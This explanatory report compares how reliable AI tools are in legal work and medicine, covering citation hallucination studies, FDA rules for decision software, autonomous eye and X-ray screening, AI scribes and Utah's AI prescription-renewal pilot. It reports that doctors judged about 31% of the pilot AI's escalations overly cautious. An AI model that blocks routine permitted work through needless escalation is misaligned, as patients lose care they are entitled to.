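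The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* also reports that o1-preview introduced some hallucinations, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many as students using no AI, who also made things up or got them wrong. The trial measured supervised work, because students could fix the AI's drafts before handing them in, so it doesn't show how good the unedited drafts were. Experienced lawyers would probably gain less from AI than students.

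Drafting contracts with AI also carries a risk because the output may become binding. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) gives the example of a polished privacy clause that fails to separate the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data from those of the company that only processes it. The clause cites nothing, so checking citations would not catch the error.

### From most to least reliable

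These tests used different scales, questions and years, so the order below is only rough.

| Task | AI result | Human baseline | Treatment in bar opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 94.8% (best), 80.2% (average) | 70.1% | ABA: depends on tool and task |
| Legal research, mostly within one jurisdiction | 78–81% for accuracy | Lower than every AI product | Verify the authorities |
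| Summarising documents | 77.2% (best) | Lower than every AI tool | ABA: lighter review after a test |
| Extracting contract clauses | 86–89% for finding them, but content errors in about half of those found | None in the same test | ABA: as for summaries |
| Redlining contracts | Below the lawyers | 79.7% | Lawyer's judgment |
| Surveying the law of fifty states | 58–64% (commercial tools), 83% (STARA) | At most about 92% | Verify the authorities |
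| Multi-step research in company filings | 55.2% | 70.1% | No specific rule |
| Advice on unsettled law | No good measurement | No good measurement | Reserved for the lawyer |

Advice comes last as much because there is little evidence as because the results are poor. Advice is hard to test because a test needs an agreed answer, and lawyers disagree about unsettled law almost by definition. The closest evidence is from the 2025 research report, in which lawyers had an advantage on questions that needed context and judgment-based synthesis. This weakly supports the bars' decision to reserve advice for lawyers.

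Bar associations are strictest about legal research, which is among the tasks AI does best. That may be reasonable, because citations are quick to check. The ABA's example of work that can get lighter review, summarizing, is more worrying because omissions are hard to spot.

In the covenant study, when all four systems agreed that a report contained no threshold, they were wrong about 5% of the time, or about 1% on a narrower definition of a threshold. If 300 of the 360 AI summaries of supply contracts that the buyer's lawyer relied on mention no exit clause, the same error rates would mean that between 3 and 15 of those 300 contracts have one. Supply contracts may be easier or harder to read than annual reports, so the real number could lie outside this range. Whether the missed clauses matter depends on whether one of them is in the contract with the company's main supplier.

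None of these tests covers generating ideas, which the ABA also treats as suitable for less checking. It is hard to define an error when the output is a list of arguments to look into.

### Does "built for law" predict fewer errors?

Some institutions rely heavily on the distinction between legal and general-purpose AI tools. The ABA accepts that lawyers may have reason to check a tool's output less if the tool was designed for legal practice. According to Williams, the New York court system's internal policy treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing and research.

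The Stanford results offer only limited support for this. The legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but they could search while GPT-4 had to answer from memory, so the comparison mostly shows the value of searching. Models are very poor at recalling citations unaided. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models without search on material from 1,000 US court opinions, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at retrieving or completing the right citation. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time, when it would have been safer to say they didn't know.

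Legal products have less of an advantage over a general model that can also search. In the 2025 research report, ChatGPT matched the legal products on overall accuracy and beat them on five of the ten question types. The legal products scored six points higher on source quality, which helps a lawyer who checks the answer.

Legal products can also do worse than general methods. In the survey of state law, a standard system that gave a general model the relevant statutes to read scored 66%, higher than both the Westlaw and Lexis tools. STARA, which is also a specialised legal tool, did much better than all of them, so designing for law can help. The difference in scores came from the engineering. STARA breaks up each legal code while keeping its structure and cross-references, whereas Westlaw's tool limited questions to 300 characters, too few to define the terms properly.

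These tests have gaps. The October 2025 report left out the market leaders, the state-law survey covered a single field, and companies have released newer models since. But nothing in them suggests that a tool is accurate because it is "designed for lawyers". A lawyer can learn more by asking whether the tool can search the right sources and how it has scored on the task in question. Legal tools may still be preferable because they protect client information better, but that doesn't reduce the need to check their output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the author of filings that a federal court examined in October 2026 admitted using statements of law from one of Westlaw's AI tools without checking them.

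### Do errors get harder to spot as they get rarer?

Invented citations have become rarer, though not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented. The figure fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

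A quick check is much less informative when fake citations are rarer. Suppose a lawyer looks up five citations from a long draft, and each has the same independent chance of being fake. If that chance is 25%, the lawyer finds at least one fake 76% of the time. If it is 1.23%, the lawyer finds one only 6% of the time and will usually conclude that the draft is clean. Newer models also cite more cases per document and choose more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

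The errors that remain are also subtler. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from court opinions and briefs to test whether AI could catch the bad ones. Verma works at Bloomberg, which sells legal research. When the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, 14 model configurations caught it 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right and only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept any page on the right topic. On a small sample, three legal analysts agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the supposed errors were debatable.

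Automated checkers are also less useful when errors are rare. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, caught 60% of the citations with wrong pages in court opinions but also flagged 13% of the good citations. If 200 of 1,000 citations had wrong pages, it would flag about 225, and just over half of those flags would be correct. If only 20 had wrong pages, it would catch 12 and raise about 128 false alarms. A clerk who investigates 140 flags to find 12 errors may soon stop taking the flags seriously.

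AI citation checkers do better on serious errors than on wrong page numbers, which are often clerical slips. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 83% of misstated holdings when it had access to legal databases and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The system did poorly on page numbers, partly because free databases often lack them. It also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had left in appeal briefs filed before 2022.

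## When may medical AI act without a clinician's review?

Regulators let medical AI act alone on a few narrow screening tasks, usually after its maker has tested it on the kind of patients it will serve. In the United States, the best-known examples screen for diabetic eye disease. In Europe, companies have also won certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays and mammograms by itself. For most other medical AI, a clinician decides what to do with the output.

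### Two routes in federal law

The FDA's powers over medical software depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software is excluded. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. The FDA issued it in January 2026 to replace a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

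Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of the statute's conditions. The examples below come from the guidance transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals. | Summarises a radiologist's written findings | Reads the scan itself |
| It works from medical information, such as test results or published studies. | Uses one blood glucose result from the patient's record | Uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
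| It supports a clinician's decision. | Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor to consider | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient |
| The clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. | Suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guidelines | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies behind the ranking |

The FDA recommends that makers meet the last condition by describing the intended patients, the required inputs, and how they developed and validated the software. The output should also identify any information missing for the particular patient. But the condition concerns what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do, so the software doesn't become a device because a hurried doctor accepts every suggestion. Lawyers have to verify each citation they file, whereas this condition requires only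 that the software be intended to let a doctor do a similar check.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician under time pressure is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and is more likely to over-rely on it. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems may therefore be exempt from regulation, but the FDA regulates one that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours.

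The FDA reads the statute as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific directive. The 2026 guidance makes an exception where only one option is clinically appropriate. For example, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that recommends a single antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions, provided it meets the other conditions. The exception is sensible when other options would be added only to fill out a list. However, the software's maker has to judge whether a second option is appropriate, and a doctor may accept one suggestion with less thought than a list of five.

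Software meant for diagnosis or treatment is generally a device if it fails any of the four conditions. Many devices still leave the decision to a clinician, such as a sepsis alarm that a nurse or doctor responds to. If software will diagnose from an image that no clinician interprets, its maker normally has to show the FDA how accurate it is before selling it.

The FDA has made one exception to testing first. Its *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets makers of certain digital devices for chronic disease ask the agency not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. The pilot is tied to care under a federal payment model, and the FDA began taking statements of interest in January 2026.

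### The first autonomous diagnostic system

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which lets a primary care clinic screen for this damage without an eye specialist.

IDx-DR tests whether an adult with diabetes who has never been diagnosed with retinopathy has more than a mild form of it. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their quality, and staff retake them if necessary, sometimes after using eye drops to widen the pupils. Another algorithm looks for typical signs of damage and combines them into a positive or negative result. The clinic refers patients to an eye specialist if the result is positive or the photographs remain unreadable. Patients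 with a negative result return for screening in a year.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, and three experienced readers at a specialist centre graded them without knowing the AI's answer. The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial and employed some of the researchers, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and held the results.

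For 852 patients, the trial had both the centre's grading and a final output from the AI.

| AI output | Disease, according to the reading centre | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Photographs unreadable | 10 | 23 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. After preplanned statistical adjustments, the readable cases gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA, though the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 82%. The formal test was easier to pass, since it only required the company to show a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 77.5%.

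The referral rules reduce the harm from these errors. The 65 false alarms would each send a patient to an unnecessary appointment, but a specialist would examine the patient before any treatment. The 25 missed patients would be screened again a year later, and none of them had the most advanced form of the disease. This protection is limited, though, because the AI missed three of the 19 patients whose detailed scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, which directly threatens sight.

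Referring the unreadable cases also matters, because nearly a third of those patients had the disease. With referral, screening catches 183 of the 208 people with disease (88%), but it would have caught 173 (83%) if clinics had sent the unreadable cases home.

A product's advertised accuracy may depend on how it was tested. An almost identical version of the AI reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, ten points higher than in real clinics, where the staff were newly trained and the reference standard was stricter. In earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, so the AI may well have done better than the usual examination, although it was never tested against those specialists on the same patients.

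IDx-DR tests only for diabetic retinopathy, so it can miss other diseases that an eye specialist might notice. In the trial, it did not flag six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, although the researchers had not designed the trial to measure this. A patient who takes a negative result to mean healthy eyes could skip an examination they need.

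The FDA authorised the product for a specific use, and the trial had tested it with a specific camera. When the maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, paired a new version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, it ran another trial at eight clinics in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes this trial as preregistered, although registration came 26 days after enrolment began. Even so, few law firms get comparable test results when a vendor changes the model behind a research tool.

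### How many patients does autonomous screening reach?

The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives its sensitivity as 96% and specificity as 88%. These figures come from a different trial, so they don't prove that EyeArt is better. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of a third system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

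Clinics have had a billing code for this kind of screening since 2021, and the maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023.

Screening also helps only if patients attend the follow-up appointment. In one study summarised in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, 99 of 279 patients in the AI group attended within three months, against 14 of 117 in the comparison group. That is a large improvement, but nearly two-thirds of the AI group still did not attend. The AI in that study assisted human graders rather than working alone.

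### Normal X-rays and mammograms in Europe

Radiologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. The Lithuanian company Oxipit won the first European certification (a CE mark) for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist's review. Any X-ray the software does not clear goes to a radiologist.

The maker can tune such software to be more or less cautious. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite studies in which a cautious setting caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 600 of them normal. If the software caught 99% of the 400 abnormal X-rays, it would wrongly clear about four. It would correctly clear 168 to 402 of the normal ones, and radiologists would read the rest.

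*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a January 2026 review of the evidence, reports an average sensitivity of 97.8% for the software. Radiologists in other studies caught between 53.6% and 95.5% of abnormalities, depending on their experience and the disease. In one study of more than half a million X-rays, the software could sort 54.8% of them without a radiologist.

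These figures depend on what counts as normal, and researchers have used different definitions. Old scarring may be unremarkable in an 80-year-old but worrying in a 25-year-old. A clean X-ray can also be falsely reassuring. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows, and the software may not be given the symptoms.

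In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first certification for AI that reports breast screening examinations as normal without a radiologist (Vara, 2026). European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, although Vara estimates that about 97% are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist will still read every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara sets the software's threshold separately for each site and monitors performance daily, partly because changing the X-ray machine can affect the results.

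More than half of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara's software, which handles over 250,000 screenings a month. Those figures include uses where radiologists read every image. For patients, the most important number will be how many cancers are among the examinations the AI clears. Measuring that takes a long time, because a missed tumour may only be found at a later screening or when the patient notices a lump.

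Britain does not allow this kind of reporting yet. Nash and colleagues explain that its medical radiation regulations require a human to sign off every X-ray report, however accurate the software. Patients there may also be reluctant. In a survey Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

### Can the FDA test a chatbot like a doctor?

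An eye-screening system gives one of three outputs, so its maker can count its mistakes, whereas a chatbot that answers any medical question could make countless kinds of mistakes. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. One candidate is Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), the software now has a status that speeds up FDA review but does not permit sale.

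In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a different approach, inspired by how medicine examines and licenses doctors. The agency reasoned that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the usual way (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A generative device would instead take standardised tests and then go through some form of clinical confirmation, which could mean running it silently alongside normal care or trying it on actors trained to play patients.

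The FDA would judge risk by how much the device does alone, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of an error could be. Lenz (2026), an expert in device regulation, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency's paper does not explain how makers should derive the pass mark. The FDA's paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of sampled outputs. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

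Licensing works for doctors partly because they take the exam after years of supervised training, and because a doctor who knows one branch of medicine well usually has sound basic knowledge of the others. A model that passes the same exam may still fail on an easy question worded differently, so the monitoring would probably matter more than the exam. The FDA has adopted none of this, and its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

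### Who answers for the result?

Medical bodies mostly hold clinicians responsible for how they use AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised its members in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Britain's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI.

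Under a policy the American Medical Association adopted in 2019, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, because they are in the best position to manage the risk. The maker of IDx-DR accepts this liability by contract, although *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement exceptional. Makers of radiology AI typically state in their instructions that the clinician is responsible for all decisions. Nash and colleagues find this hard to apply when no clinician sees the image.

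Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups lobbied the FDA in October 2026 to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. They have an interest in this outcome, but their argument is strong for autonomous devices. A family doctor buys a system to read retinal photographs because they can't read the photographs themselves, so they can't check its results. The doctor can still reasonably be held responsible for using it on the right patients and making sure that those with positive results see a specialist.

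### Acts that only people may perform

Some laws reserve certain tasks for people, no matter how accurate the AI is. An Illinois psychotherapy law passed in August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or communicating with clients as a therapist. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and preparing notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session.

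Under this law, unlike the FDA's rules for devices, a company can't earn permission through a good trial. One argument for the law is that therapists deal with suicidal clients, for whom a single bad reply could be fatal, and a trial of a few hundred people might not reveal such rare failures. The argument against it, as with legal services, is that people who can't get a professional may turn to a general chatbot instead.

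California's law on health insurers, in force since January 2025, is narrower. It forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, though software can still approve a request. This difference makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient untreated. Neither law stops an insurer from having a doctor sign off on AI recommendations very quickly, which would satisfy the wording but give patients little protection.

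Other states are moving in the opposite direction. Utah, for example, has let AI renew some prescriptions in a pilot.

### AI note-taking

AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note. They may be the most common form of generative AI in medicine. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, doctors used them in more than 2.5 million appointments in a little over a year and saved more than 15,000 hours of paperwork, or roughly 20 seconds per appointment.

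Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes against the transcripts. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations, and judged 44% of these major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and about a sixth of these omissions were major. The researchers, some of whom worked for a company that makes an AI scribe, report that better prompts brought major errors below the rates in earlier studies of human note-taking.

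At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the share of affected notes would be lower.

The transcript can also be wrong. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts produced by the speech recognition model Whisper. Comparing the note with such a transcript would not reveal the error.

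The clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is expected to check it. For example, NHS England's 2025 guidance tells clinicians to review and correct the output before approving it. A doctor who checks the draft straight after the appointment can compare it with a fresh memory of the conversation. After twenty more patients, the doctor may only be able to judge whether the note sounds plausible. Omissions are harder to catch, as they are in legal research. If a patient mentions chest pain on the way out and the note leaves it out, the next doctor to read the record won't know to ask about it.

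American regulators generally treat software that only documents a visit as an administrative tool, so its maker doesn't have to prove its accuracy to the FDA, whereas an eye-screening system needs a trial. Notes with errors in a small share of sentences can therefore enter millions of records with only a clinician's signature.

### Which of the seven criteria medicine uses

Medicine uses all seven criteria, and the FDA gives several of them more legal weight than bar associations do. Ease of checking helps determine whether software counts as a device, whereas no bar opinion examined earlier makes it an explicit test. The FDA judges the kind of tool by its intended use, so a product's authorisation doesn't extend to other diseases or patients. The kind of task matters most in the Illinois and California laws. The stakes and the tool's autonomy determine how much evidence its maker needs.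 Who is answerable is the least settled of the seven criteria.

The biggest difference is in the role of track record. The American Bar Association lets a lawyer's good experience with a tool support lighter checking. If a family doctor judged an eye-screening system that way over 40 patients, perhaps ten of them would have the disease. The doctor would hear from specialists about the patients the AI referred, but nobody would examine the ones it cleared, so missed cases would stay hidden. In the trial, every patient had the expert photographs, whatever the AI concluded.

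Even if the doctor could check all 40, ten people with disease are too few to show how reliably the system detects it. A system that catches only 70% of cases would still find at least nine of the ten about 15% of the time. Abràmoff and colleagues had 198 such patients, and their estimate of the share of cases detected still had a range of about nine percentage points.

Premarket evidence covers one version of the software at the sites where the maker tested it, and performance can fall when the patients or equipment change. Clinicians can correct for this by checking the software's results themselves. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This would show a hospital how the software performs on its own patients, including in cases that nobody would otherwise review.

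## What happened when Utah let AI renew prescriptions?

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The state's written conditions cover which drugs the system can renew, when it must hand a patient to a doctor, and how many cases doctors must check before it can act alone. In August, doctors were still approving every renewal. The pilot has therefore produced some evidence on how often doctors agree with the AI, but none on what happens when renewals go out without a doctor checking them first.

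### What the state waived

Normally only a licensed clinician can renew a prescription. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend such rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. In this case the company is Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the text that both sides signed in October 2025.

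Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a Doctronic doctor for being the named prescriber on a renewal if the doctor relied only on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who signs a standing order for vaccinations remains answerable to a licensing board, but Utah has largely removed that accountability for these renewals. Patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

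### Which renewals the AI may handle

The AI can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids, which the law restricts because people abuse them. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

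Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription histories. It then asks whether the drug is working, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If it approves the renewal, it sends a pharmacy the prescription, labelled as AI-generated. Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026).

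The system must send a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the case falls outside clinical guidelines, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

These rules resemble a nurse's standing order, but a nurse can see that a patient is breathless or confused, while the AI has only the patient's answers, a photograph and a list of past prescriptions.

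### Three phases of review

Two published accounts differ on how doctors will check the AI, and the agreement supports neither. Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
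|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

From phase two onwards, doctors would still review the AI's decisions, but patients could collect their drugs before a doctor had looked at the case.

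Requiring 250 patients in total is much more lenient than requiring 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so the second rule would mean at least 2,250 checks. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug. Common drugs will account for most of the patients, so phase one could end before doctors have checked any renewals of some rarer drugs.

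The agreement also doesn't set minimum scores for Doctronic on the measures it lists, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The state did set minimum agreement rates for a second company, Legion Health, whose AI will renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

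### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations. A second doctor looked at the disagreements, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors thought the AI was right to escalate in 69% of the escalated cases and overly cautious in the other 31%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, assuming that the 97% refers to the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports the figure as 69% of physicians agreeing with the AI's denials, which makes it sound like a poll of doctors.

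| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second thought renewal was appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor thought renewal was appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought this was overly cautious | 87 |

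Neither article gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Because the pilot was still in phase one, the results probably cover no more than 250 patients. If doctors had reviewed 150 recommended renewals, for example, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 96% because of statistical uncertainty alone.

### Why 91% agreement is not a 9% error rate

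When doctors disagreed with a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, and had not found the renewal to be wrong. Some of these patients presumably got their drugs once the result arrived. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The company rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot's progress.

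The true error rate could also be higher than 9%, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a specialist had stopped the drug, the AI and the doctor might both approve the renewal. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, raised the problem of omitted medical history at its May meeting.

The 97% figure is probably too high as well. The second doctor seems to have seen only the cases in which the first had objected, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second doctor might well have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

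All of these doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in leaving phase one. They also reviewed a recommendation that the AI had already made, which risks automation bias. The state has since begun an independent review. In the best test, outside doctors would question the same patients, with access to full medical records and without knowing the AI's answer. The IDx-DR eye-screening trial used a similar blind comparison.

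Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations too cautious. That would help patients who needed no doctor, but it would make the first results less informative, because doctors would have checked a more cautious version than the one in use. The state's AI office wrote that it was not rushing to make the system less cautious.

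### Missing records and riskier drugs

A list of past prescriptions leaves out much of what a doctor might want to know. Suppose a patient takes an antidepressant, and another doctor has since diagnosed bipolar disorder. That diagnosis matters for the antidepressant, but the AI may not have that information unless the patient mentions it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or give them a free video visit with a clinician (*Policy Memorandum*, 6 May 2026). It decided that Doctronic should recommend these options but let patients decline both and record their reasons. The office cited an estimate from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people who need the service most.

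The office also argued that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve queues of refill requests with little review, and pharmacists in Utah can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, while Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 90 days. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

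The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Under the proposal, patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any "yes" would send them to a doctor. They would also need to see a doctor after about 90 days, with current laboratory results on file. The state later told the medical board that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

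Several clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed some drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The office acted after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. That is a good argument for consulting the boards before a pilot starts.

### Who pays if a renewal harms a patient?

Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally liable. When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient whose renewal caused a serious bleed might therefore have struggled to recover anything, despite the insurance.

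The May memorandum called for Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for claims about renewals. The office reasoned that the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. The state later said its improvements to the pilot included updated terms that clarify liability.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised the problem in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. She has also noted that courts have not settled who is liable for such errors, mostly because no one has brought them a case. Because the named prescriber is largely protected from discipline, patients depend heavily on the company's liability, so these terms matter more than they would in an ordinary clinic.

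### The medical board asks the state to stop

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and interactions. Without this, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

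The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role is advisory. Its main argument is that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a fair answer for phase one, but the board's deeper objection was to the later phases, which the response defended mainly by describing the safeguards. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the members present on 21 May, including two who had not signed the board's letter, voted unanimously to ratify it.

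The two sides disagree partly because the board described how a careful doctor should handle a refill, while the state described how busy clinics often do. If many doctors approve refills with little thought, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. But the state doesn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit. It has put off most measurements of benefit until later phases, and as long as doctors approve every renewal, the pilot can't show how much of their time the AI would save.

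Mello's assessment falls between these positions. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her article, in which she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but finds little evidence of how well the system performed before launch. Doctronic had offered the state a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both company founders were among the researchers, and the study did not test renewals.

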